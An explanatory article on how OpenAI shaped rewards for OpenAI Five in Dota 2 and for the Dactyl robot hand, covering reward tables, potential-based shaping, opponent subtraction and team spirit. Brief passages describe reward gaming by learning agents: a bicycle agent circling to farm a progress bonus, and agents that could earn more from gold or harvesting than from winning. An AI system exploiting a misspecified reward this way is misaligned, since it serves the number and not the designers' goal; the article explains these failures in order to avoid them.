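# Reward shaping in OpenAI Five and Dactyl

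## The two tasks and the idea of a shaped reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward the next time. If engineers reward only the result that matters, such as winning a game, a program that starts out acting at random may take a very long time to learn anything. They therefore often add smaller rewards for progress along the way. This is called reward shaping.

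Two projects that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2018 used reward shaping. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. Dactyl learned to turn a block in the fingers of a robot hand. OpenAI trained both with the same learning algorithm and code, but their rewards had little in common. Its staff wrote a table of about twenty events for Dota and a formula with three terms for the hand.

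### Dota 2 and the block in the hand

In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Streams of weak computer-controlled units called creeps walk toward the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, spend the gold on items, and grow much stronger during the game. Towers and other buildings stand in the way, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main structure in the enemy base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

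A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. The software runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 actions a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the main technical account of the project, compares this with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in Go. OpenAI Five played a slightly reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts handled some tasks, such as the order of purchases.

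Dactyl's task is to turn a block to match a target orientation. A person places the block on the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), against 7 for a typical robot arm, according to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018). Once the block is close enough to the target, the system receives a new target. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the system entirely in simulation, then ran it on the physical hand and counted successes in a row. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds without reaching a target, or reached 50 targets. The system issued about 12 commands a second, so even the slowest success came within about a thousand decisions. The result of a Dota game comes after about twenty times as many decisions.

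### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the function that maps what the program observes to what it does. In both projects it was a neural network, and its output was a probability for each available action. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero. After every action the policy receives a reward, which may be positive, negative or (most often, in many tasks) zero. What training tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

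R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. OpenAI (2018), announcing OpenAI Five, reported that its latest training run started with γ at 0.998. At that setting, a reward 1,000 decisions away, a little over two minutes of Dota, counts for about 14% as much as an immediate one. The value function is the average return from following a given policy from a given situation. Its exact value is unknown, so a second network, or a second output of the same network, learns to estimate it.

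Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained both systems. It runs the current policy for a while and compares the rewards that followed each action with the value function's estimate. It then makes actions that did better than the estimate more probable and those that did worse less probable. A limit on the size of each update keeps the new policy close to the one that gathered the data. PPO trains the policy only to earn reward, so it does not correct for any difference between the reward and the designers' goals, such as winning the game or rotating the block.

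Dactyl learned by handling simulated blocks, while OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. The newest version played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%, which OpenAI did to avoid what it called strategy collapse. This self-play supplies an opponent of suitable strength at every stage, but a player's win rate against itself can't measure progress because it stays near one half however good the player becomes.

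Berner and colleagues tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates skill from match results. They kept a pool of 83 reference agents with fixed ratings, played each new version against the agents nearest to it in skill, and adjusted its rating over 750 games. An agent that acts at random is rated 0. OpenAI's hand-scripted player, which can beat beginners but not amateurs, is rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions, OG, is rated 254. A gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins roughly 80% of the time, so the scripted player is about eighteen such gaps below the version that beat OG.

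Ratings from different pools can't be compared. OpenAI's 2018 announcement rated semi-professional play at 70 in the one-against-one game, but on the 2019 scale a script that loses to amateurs has a rating of 105. The 2019 ratings are also somewhat unfair to early versions of OpenAI Five, because the team rated every version on the final edition of the game, while the early ones had trained on older editions.

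### Credit assignment

Suppose the only reward in Dota were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each of the five heroes makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, so about 100,000 decisions would share a single reward. A won game contains plenty of blunders, and PPO cannot directly distinguish them from the moves that won it. Over many games, blunders occur more often in losses, but any one decision usually affects the result so little, compared with everything else that happens, that it takes a lot of games to detect the difference. Berner and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of the agent's many actions led to the final reward. A team game makes this harder because it is also unclear which of the five heroes earned a win.

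Discounting makes matters worse. With γ at 0.998, the result of a 20,000-step game is scaled down to about four parts in a billion billion in the return for the first decision, which is effectively zero. Moving γ closer to 1 restores the signal but makes it noisier, because the return for each decision then includes everything that happens for a long stretch afterwards, most of which that decision did not cause. An accurate value function would help a lot, because a move that improved the team's chances of winning would earn credit at once. But the value function has to be learned from the same one number per game.

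In other tasks the result may never come. In his lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) takes the idea of shaping from psychology. An animal or child rewarded only for completing a complicated task may never get the reward, because random behavior may never complete the task. In his example, a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. One side always wins a game of Dota, so the agent always gets a signal. But a robot hand that moves its fingers at random could easily drop the block every time before matching a single target.

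A sparse reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the real goal. A shaped reward, also called a dense reward, adds rewards for intermediate progress, so the learner gets feedback every few seconds or every step. In Dota, these were for things like gold and fallen towers, and in Dactyl, for each bit of rotation toward the target. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) reports that good shaping can greatly speed up learning in walking robots, but that naively written rewards can conflict with the behavior the designer wants. Because a shaped reward differs from the original one, the policy that collects the most of it may not be the best at the original task.

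### Potential-based shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theory of shaping, quotes their account and illustrates the mistake with a simple example. A bicycle can move forward or back along a short row of positions that leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gives −1 + 3 = 2, and a step back still gives −1. One step forward and one step back therefore give a total reward of 1 and return the bicycle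 to where it started. A hundred of these round trips earn as much as reaching the goal, and the bicycle can keep repeating them to earn more.

The fix is to make the penalty for a step back equal to the bonus for a step forward. Each position gets a score, called its potential, and the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9. The bonus for a move is the potential of the new position minus that of the old. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip therefore totals −2, the same as two steps with no bonus.

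Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state of the world, and add to the ordinary reward, on every move from a state s to a next state s′, the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then the new reward has the same best policies as the old one. This holds for any Φ, even one that measures progress poorly.

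A short sum shows why. Follow any policy from a starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same thing happens between the second bracket and the third, and all the way down the line. After T steps only two terms are left:

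γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and so does the first term, provided that Φ is bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which also removes the first term. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) in total, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal under the original.

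The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but it matters. Without it, a step that raises the potential by 3 earns a reward of 3, and stepping back one move later loses 3, which is discounted to 3γ. The round trip therefore gains 3(1 − γ), or 0.006 at γ = 0.998. A penalty per step as large as the bicycle's would outweigh this small gain, but the theorem does not cover shaping without γ.

Shaping of this kind doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change when the learner finds out how good its actions are. Suppose Φ is the value function of the best possible policy. The best action in any state then has an expected immediate reward of exactly zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The reward for each action already accounts for its later consequences, so the learner doesn't have to trace later rewards back to earlier actions. Nobody has that function beforehand, since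 finding it amounts to solving the task, but a rough guess is often easy to make. For a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward to expect on the way there.

They also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any change to the reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy score highest. The designer can rule this out only by knowing more about how the particular task works. They traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses of the wrong form. Many bonuses of other forms do no harm in the task at hand, but the designer has no proof of this beforehand and has to train the system to find out. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, and a real training run stops short of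 that. A badly chosen potential leaves the best policy unchanged but may make it slower to find.

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI cite the theorem and describe their Dota reward as "modeled loosely" on potential-based shaping, but they concede that the theorem's guarantees do not apply to it.

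## The table of rewards in OpenAI Five

OpenAI's staff gave weights to a list of separate events instead of using a potential, which is a single score for the whole state of the game. Berner and colleagues list 21 events, chosen because Dota players generally agree that they are good or bad for a team. After each decision, a hero receives the sum of the weights for whatever has just happened to it or its team. Two corrections then adjust that sum for the other team's rewards and the time on the game clock, and a setting called team spirit shares it among teammates.

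| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Damage to the enemy ancient, from full health to zero | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a shrine (a building that heals heroes) | 2.25 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Each hero on the team |
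| Destroying the last enemy barracks, which unlocks "mega" creeps | 4 | Each hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its carrier once | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Death of the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop | −2 | Each hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero alone |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero alone |
| Last hit (the blow that kills an enemy creep) | −0.16 | The hero alone |
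| Deny (the blow that kills a creep of one's own side) | 0.15 | The hero alone |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero alone |
| Each unit of gold spent on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | The hero alone |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero alone |
| Change in health, from zero to full | 2 | The hero alone |
| Change in mana (the energy that spells use up), from zero to full | 0.75 | The hero alone |
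| Each second in the wrong lane, a training-only penalty | −0.15 | The hero alone |

The training code divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so only the proportions between the weights matter. Doubling every number in the table would have changed very little.

Each of the five heroes receives a team reward in full. Destroying a tier 1 tower, the type farthest from a team's base, therefore adds 5 × 2.25 = 11.25 to the team's total. One hero would have to gain 1,875 gold to add as much. When heroes pool their rewards completely, a team event counts five times as much as a solo event with the same weight.

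### Gold, kills and last hits

Good players try to kill enemy heroes and get last hits, but both have negative weights because the gold and experience they bring are already rewarded. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience. The gold adds 1.8 to the reward and the experience adds 0.4, so the hero would receive 2.2 without a separate weight for kills. The weight of −0.6 reduces this to 1.6. A kill is still well worth making, but less so compared with, say, attacking a tower.

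Berner and colleagues explain the last-hit entry in the same way. They put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4 after the deduction, so gold and experience contribute about 0.56. Lowering the weight on gold would have been a cruder fix, because it would also have cut the reward for gold from every other source.

A hero keeps the reward for gold when it spends or loses the gold. A reward for the gold a hero currently holds would have penalized buying items, which is the purpose of gold. Heroes also get a reward for spending gold, a tenth as large per unit, but only for purchases they make without the courier.

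### Health and buildings

The table puts 2 points on a hero's health, but they are not spread evenly. If x is the fraction of full health that the hero has left, its health score is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2.

This function equals 1 at full health, 0.71875 at half health and 0 at zero health. With the weight of 2, falling from full to half health reduces the reward by 2 × (1 − 0.71875) = 0.5625. Falling from half health to zero reduces it by 2 × 0.71875 = 1.4375, about two and a half times as much for the same number of hit points. A linear function would subtract 1 for each half.

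OpenAI made the health reward steeper at low health so that health counts more when a hero is close to dying. Its slope is (1 + 4(1 − x)³)/2, where x is the fraction of health remaining. The slope rises from 0.5 at full health to 2.5 at zero, so a hit point near zero health is worth about five times as much as one near full health. Dying subtracts another 1 from the reward. Berner and colleagues report that they set the health function once and never tuned it.

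This penalty did not make the final agent timid. Human players are often cautious when their hero is badly hurt, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge very well when an attack with a wounded hero was worth the risk. Other rewards can outweigh the penalty, and a hero that heals from half health to full regains the 0.5625 it lost.

The reward for mana is linear. A spell that uses 40% of a hero's mana immediately lowers the reward by 0.3, which the hero regains as its mana refills. Casting a spell is therefore worthwhile only if it causes an event rewarded elsewhere in the table or makes one more likely.

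Two-thirds of the reward for a building is proportional to the damage done, and the remaining third is a lump sum given when the building falls. For a tier 1 tower, that is 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for the destruction. A team that brings the tower down to half health and leaves earns 0.75 per hero, while a team that destroys it earns 2.25 per hero. The damage part gives heroes feedback on every hit, which helps with credit assignment. The lump sum gives them a reason to finish, which matters because a tower with very little health left still shoots at them.

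### Subtracting the other team's rewards

Both teams in a training game usually run the same network, which creates a problem for any reward for progress. If the two teams left each other alone and collected gold from creeps, all ten heroes would earn steady rewards, PPO would make this behavior more probable on both sides, and nobody would be trying to win. To guard against such "positive-sum situations", OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward.

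Call the rewards of one team a₁ to a₅, with average ā, and those of the other team b₁ to b₅, with average b̄. A hero on the first team then receives aᵢ − b̄, and a hero on the second receives bᵢ − ā. The first team's total is

(a₁ + … + a₅) − 5b̄ = 5ā − 5b̄,

and the second team's total is 5b̄ − 5ā. The two cancel, so the ten rewards always sum to zero. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, the average hero earns nothing from it. Only a lead over the other team pays.

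The subtraction also creates penalties that the table does not list. The table has no entry for losing a tower, but when a tier 1 tower falls, each hero on the team that lost it receives −2.25. The agent therefore learns to defend towers from the same reward that encourages it to destroy them. Similarly, winning gives each hero 5 and losing gives each hero −5.

Each opponent also receives a fifth of a hero's solo rewards, with the sign reversed. A hero that dies loses 1, and each of its five opponents gains 0.2. If the hero's health falls from half to zero, each opponent gains another 0.2875, compared with 0.1125 for a fall from full health to half. The health curve therefore also encourages heroes to finish off a wounded enemy.

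### Weighting by game time

Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that the rewards grow with them. A hero that struggles to kill one weak creep at the start can often kill many with a single blow near the end. Without a correction, most of the reward in a game would come from its last part, and Berner and colleagues write that the learning procedure would then concentrate on the late game and ignore the early one. They therefore multiply every reward except the one for winning or losing by

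0.6^(T/10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.77 at minute 5, 0.36 at minute 20 and 0.13 at minute 40, and it halves roughly every 13.6 minutes.

A team fight illustrates both corrections. Suppose two heroes on team A each kill an enemy, and one hero on team B kills one of A's. Each killer gains 300 gold and 200 experience, as in the earlier example, and so receives 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6. Each hero that dies started at full health, so it loses 2 for health and 1 for dying. The other four heroes are elsewhere on the map. For simplicity, the calculation omits mana and any health the survivors lose.

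Team A's average is (1.6 + 1.6 − 3)/5 = 0.04, and team B's is (1.6 − 3 − 3)/5 = −0.88. Subtracting the opposing team's average therefore adds 0.88 to the reward of every hero on team A and takes 0.04 from that of every hero on team B.

| Hero | Raw reward | After subtraction | At minute 5 | At minute 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, each of the two killers | 1.60 | 2.48 | 1.92 | 0.32 |
| Team A, the hero that dies | −3.00 | −2.12 | −1.64 | −0.27 |
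| Team A, each of the two absent heroes | 0 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Team B, the killer | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| Team B, each of the two heroes that die | −3.00 | −3.04 | −2.35 | −0.39 |
| Team B, each of the two absent heroes | 0 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

After the subtraction, team A's total is 4.6 and team B's is −4.6. Two members of team A were nowhere near the fight, yet each receives 0.88 for it, more than a third of what the killers get. The subtraction keeps the two sides from cooperating, but it also gives heroes rewards unrelated to what they did. PPO has to average out this noise over many games.

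Gold and experience from a fight count six times as much at minute 5 as at minute 40. This time-based factor is meant to offset the far larger amounts of gold and experience that fights usually involve at minute 40. Berner and colleagues describe it as a simple renormalization. It can only be right on average, since some games develop faster than others.

The reward for winning keeps its full size, so it becomes more important relative to the other rewards as the game goes on. At minute 5, a tier 1 tower gives each hero 2.25 × 0.77 = 1.74, and a win would give about three times as much. At minute 40, the tower gives 0.29, and a win gives 17 times as much. A barracks has a larger weight in the table than a win, 6 against 5, but by minute 40 its reward is only 0.78. From about the fourth minute onward, winning gives a larger reward than any other single entry.

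The factor also works as an extra discount. Ten minutes of play contain 4,500 decisions, so a fall to 60% over ten minutes is equivalent to multiplying by about 0.99989 per decision. At any point in the game, the agent therefore discounts future gold and towers slightly more steeply than the win.

### The 2018 list and the 2019 table

OpenAI published an earlier list of weights when it announced OpenAI Five in June 2018. Gold, experience, health, mana, dying, killing a hero and unlocking mega creeps have the same weights in that list as in the 2019 table, and the health curve has the same purpose and quartic form. Several other numbers look quite different.

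| Entry | June 2018 | 2019 | Change in what heroes receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of tier 1 or 4, shrine | 0.75 | 2.25 | None |
| Tower of tier 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| Tower of tier 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | None |
| Barracks | 2 | 6 | None |
| Ancient | 2.5 | 5 | Same total together with the win, before time weighting |
| Win | 2.5 | 5 | Same total together with the ancient, before time weighting |
| Wrong lane | −0.02 | −0.15 per second | Probably none |
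| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 | A quarter smaller |
| Last hit | 0.16 | −0.16 | Opposite sign |
| Courier death | No entry | −2 | New |
| Aegis | No entry | 5 | New |
| Gold spent without the courier | No entry | 0.0006 | New |

The building weights seem to have tripled, but they pay the same. In 2018 a standing building gave its owners a score of

weight × (1 + 2 × fraction of health left).

An undamaged tier 1 tower was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 to each hero on the side that owned it. Damage could take away 1.5, and the tower's fall took away the remaining 0.75, the same two-thirds and one-third split as in the 2019 table. The owners lose reward in the 2018 list, while the attackers gain it in the 2019 table, but the results are the same after each side subtracts the other's average reward.

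In 2018, the ancient's weight of 2.5 gave 5 for the damage and 2.5 for the destruction. A separate reward of 2.5 for winning brought the total to 10. In 2019, the total was again 10, with 5 for the damage and 5 for the win.

The time weighting makes these two totals unequal in practice. As written in 2018, the factor multiplied all rewards, including the one for winning. The factor is about 0.1 at minute 45, the length of a typical game, so destroying the ancient and winning earned about 1 under the 2018 rules. Under the 2019 rules, the win keeps its full 5 and the damage to the ancient adds about 0.5, for a total of about 5.5. OpenAI had therefore raised the reward for winning a typical game more than fivefold while leaving the nominal total at 10. The 2018 rules also penalized a late defeat much less than an early one, which gave a losing team some reason to prolong the game.

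The lane penalty is probably another change of units. OpenAI Five makes 7.5 decisions per second, so a penalty of 0.02 per decision comes to 0.15 per second. The 2018 list gives no unit for its figure, but it describes reward as received at each tick.

Two of the new entries follow changes in the version of Dota that OpenAI Five played. One is for the Aegis, which comes from killing Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that the team had not yet added in June 2018. The other is a penalty for losing the courier. In August 2018 the team switched from several couriers to a single one per side, and the penalty appears in the 2019 table. A script, not the policy, moved the courier, so the heroes could do little to protect their own. But the subtraction turns the penalty into a reward of 2 for every hero on the side that kills the enemy's courier, which they could learn to do.

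The last-hit weight is harder to explain. The 2018 list has 0.16, with a note that it supplements the reward for gold and experience. The list explains the minus sign on kills but has no minus sign on last hits. Berner and colleagues give −0.16 in both the December 2019 and March 2021 versions of their paper, and explain that it reduces the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4. If gold and experience contribute 0.56, a positive sign would make the total 0.72. OpenAI may have changed the sign between the two lists, or one of them may contain a misprint, but neither document gives enough information to tell.

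### Why the shaping guarantee fails

Some of the table resembles potential-based shaping. The 2018 list defines reward as the increase in a score from one tick to the next, and for health, mana and buildings this is the difference between the scores of two states. A hero that loses health and then recovers it therefore gets a net reward of about zero. Heroes can't earn points by repeatedly getting hurt and healing, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent did earn them by riding in circles.

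Even these entries leave out the γ that the theorem requires and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s). That amount splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless. The part after it adds a small reward on every decision for being in a state with a high score. With γ at 0.998, a hero at full health (Φ = 2) receives an extra 0.004 per decision. If it stays at full health for a long time, the discounted sum of these rewards approaches 2, the full value of the health score. This rewards heroes for being healthy, whether or not their health helps the team win.

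Gold breaks the pattern more seriously. Suppose a hero loses 300 gold and then earns it back. It receives a reward of 1.8 for regaining the gold but no penalty for losing it, so it ends up 1.8 ahead with the same amount of gold as before. Defining the potential as all the gold a hero has ever earned, which never goes down, would fix this, but the end of the game would then become a problem.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential has to be zero in a final state, because any score left over there would bias the total. Under this rule, a hero that had earned 20,000 gold would lose 120 points, before the corrections, when the ancient fell. OpenAI Five made no such deduction, so a policy that wins slightly less often but collects much more gold than its opponents could score higher than one that wins more.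 Because of discounting, the missing deduction has little effect on decisions early in a long game and matters mostly in the final minutes.

The time weighting causes a separate difficulty. A potential may change with time, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes in crediting Devlin and Kudenko with that extension of the theorem in 2012. The allowed form, which *MARS-RA* (2026) uses to share credit among cooperating robots, is

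F = γψ(s′, t′) − ψ(s, t),

where ψ is the time-dependent potential and t and t′ are the times at which the agent is in the two states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for this form. A state's two appearances in the sum cancel only if both use the potential as it stood while the agent was in that state.

OpenAI Five's reward applies one factor to the whole difference, so a gain and a later equal loss do not cancel. If a hero heals from half health to full at minute 5, it earns 0.5625 × 0.77 = 0.44. If it falls back to half health at minute 40, it loses only 0.5625 × 0.13 = 0.07, so it ends with the health it started with and a net reward of 0.36. A version that kept the guarantee would have subtracted a little reward at every decision in between, as the falling factor reduced the value of the hero's health. The net reward is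 tiny when the gain and loss are only a minute or two apart, since the factor falls by only 5% a minute.

The original theorem covers a single learner, but *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends it to games with many players, such as the ten heroes learning at once here. If every player's shaping is potential-based, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibria can change if any player's shaping lacks this form.

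Subtracting the other team's average reward would pass this test. If hero i has the potential Φᵢ and the opponents' potentials average Φ̄, the subtraction produces shaping with the potential Φᵢ − Φ̄, which is also a function of the state. Sharing rewards among teammates works in the same way. Even the small changes OpenAI made to the weights during training need not do harm, because the 2026 framework allows the potential to change while the agent learns. The guarantee would still be weaker than the one for a single learner, because a game like Dota may have many equilibria and the theorem doesn't determine which one self-play will reach.

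Another way to restore the guarantee is to fade out the shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a 2022 method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that shrinks the extra rewards during training until only the original reward is left. OpenAI did not do this. When it retrained the agent from scratch in 2019, it changed four settings during training but not the event weights, so the final policy was still learning from rewards for gold and towers as well as for wins.

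The missing guarantee matters in practice. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) trained agents for a small strategy game with a hand-written reward similar to OpenAI Five's. It gave 10 points for a win and 1 for each unit of resource harvested, so harvesting ten units was worth as much as winning. According to the paper, an agent in either system could earn more by doing other good things than by winning. A much larger reward for winning might fix this, but *Gym-μRTS* avoided one because, anecdotally, very large rewards make reinforcement learning algorithms perform worse.

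In Dota, the win reward is exempt from time weighting, which helps raise the value of winning relative to gold as the game goes on, without requiring a very large win reward. At minute 5, a hero that out-earns the average opponent by about 1,100 gold receives as much reward as it would for winning. At minute 40, when a team may have to choose between ending the game and collecting more gold, the hero would need a lead of about 6,400 gold.

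## Team spirit: sharing reward among five heroes

Only one hero is rewarded for each of ten of the 21 events in OpenAI Five's reward table. If a hero casts a spell that heals a teammate, the teammate receives the reward for the regained health and the healer loses a little reward for the mana spent. With these ten rewards alone, each hero would learn to look after its own health, gold and kills. All five heroes receive the same reward for the other eleven events, such as fallen towers and the win, but these events are rarer and harder to trace to one hero's decisions.

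OpenAI dealt with this through a number from 0 to 1 called team spirit, written as τ (tau). It sets how much of a hero's own reward the training code replaces with the team's average. The heroes couldn't send each other messages, so OpenAI relied on team spirit to control teamwork. They did, however, see nearly the same information about the game, including what their teammates were doing.

### How the formula divides a reward

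Let ρᵢ be the reward that hero i earns from the table, and ρ̄ the average over the five heroes on its team. The hero then receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

If one hero earns 1.0 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each of the others receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

| Team spirit | Hero that earned 1.0 | Each of the other four | Team total |
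|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The team's total and average reward are the same at every team spirit setting, so it makes no difference whether the code shares the rewards before or after subtracting the other team's average.

A team event gives each of the five heroes a reward of w, while a solo event gives w to only one, so the team event adds five times as much to the team's total at any τ. At τ = 0, the hero that makes the decision receives w in both cases and has no reason to prefer the team event. At τ = 1, rewards are averaged across the five heroes, so it still receives w for the team event but only w/5 for the solo event.

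For example, a hero might have to choose between collecting gold and helping to destroy a tier 1 tower that would not fall without that help. The hero receives a reward of 2.25 for the tower. Matching that reward takes 375 gold at τ = 0, 493 at τ = 0.3, 1,042 at τ = 0.8 and 1,875 at τ = 1. Raising τ makes the hero favor towers over gold, although the weights in the table stay the same.

Sharing also changes which fights are worth joining. In the earlier team fight example, team A killed two enemies and lost one hero. The table below shows the reward each member of team A receives after the other team's average is subtracted, ignoring the weighting for game time.

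| Team A | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two killers | 2.48 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| The hero that dies | −2.12 | −1.21 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Each of the two absent heroes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

When team spirit (τ) is 0, the hero that dies is penalized even though its team won the fight. Its reward becomes positive when τ reaches about 0.7. Below that, a hero has reason to avoid a fight in which it will probably die, even if the team would come out ahead.

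### Noise and the case for raising team spirit

OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the success of the whole team, which corresponds to τ = 1. All five then receive identical rewards, so no hero can gain at a teammate's expense. At any lower setting, two heroes who could each land the last hit on the same creep partly compete for the reward.

The drawback of a shared reward is that it depends less on a hero's own actions. A hero that wastes a spell may still get a good reward because a teammate on the other side of the map has just killed an enemy. PPO uses a sample of games to estimate the gradient, which determines how to change the network's weights, and this noise in the rewards makes the estimate less reliable. Berner and colleagues report that a lower τ reduces gradient variance early in training, so heroes get a clearer reward for learning to fight well individually.

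A simple model shows how the noise grows. Suppose that the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by equal amounts, and that each hero's action affects only its own reward. A hero then keeps a fraction 1 − 0.8τ of what it earns and receives 0.2τ of what each teammate earns. To detect the effect of one of its actions as reliably as at τ = 0, it needs more data by a factor of

1 + 4(0.2τ)²/(1 − 0.8τ)².

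| Team spirit | Data needed, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 5 |

In this model, moderate sharing requires almost no extra data, and most of the increase comes between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1. In real Dota games, heroes in the same fight have correlated rewards, and the value function can predict some of what teammates will earn, which removes that part of the noise. The model also leaves out the benefit of sharing. At τ = 0, a hero whose spell saves a teammate receives none of the teammate's reward, so even with more data it could learn the value of that help only through later team events.

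Raising τ during training gives the heroes clear feedback first and the right goal later. At the start they wander at random and have to learn basic skills, such as landing a last hit, for which their own reward is a good guide. They gain little from cooperating with teammates who can't yet play. Once the heroes can fight, more of the remaining improvement comes from coordination, and by then the value function has had time to become more accurate. Larger batches also help by averaging out noise, and OpenAI trained on about one to three million time steps per batch.

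### The schedules

OpenAI's documents give different values for τ, mostly because they describe different training runs.

| Training run | τ at the start | τ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five as announced in June 2018 | 0 | 1 |
| The experiment under way in June 2018, from the list of weights | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| The run that beat OG, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

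The first two rows may well describe the same run, with rounded numbers in the announcement. The run that beat OG began a few days after the announcement. Berner and colleagues write that they added a particular item to the game after this run had reached τ = 1, and they date the addition to 28 November 2018. The agent therefore trained with fully shared rewards for at least the last four and a half months before it played OG, the world champions.

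In 2019, OpenAI retrained the agent from scratch in a run it called Rerun. OpenAI kept τ at 0.3 for the first 13 days, by which time the agent had a TrueSkill rating of 210, and then raised τ to 0.8 over a day or two. The team planned to raise it to 1.0 next, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before that step, and the team ended training once Rerun was winning over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five.

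An agent that never trained with team spirit above 0.8 thus beat one that had trained at 1.0 for months. This shows that full sharing was not necessary to reach that level of play. It doesn't show that 0.8 is the better value, because the original run had also gone through many changes to its network, its settings and the game.

### The test of fixed values

OpenAI tested team spirit in five training runs that differed only in τ, which was set to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. Each run covered about a week of early training with a batch an eighth the size of Rerun's. OpenAI measured each run's speedup, which is the number of training iterations the standard setting of 0.3 needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating, divided by the number that run needed.

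Berner and colleagues found that τ = 0 was fastest up to a rating of about 125, which is not much better than their hand-scripted player. At ratings of 150 and 175, τ = 0.5 was fastest. The best value therefore rose as the agent improved, as expected from the argument about noise. This result is the main experimental support for raising τ.

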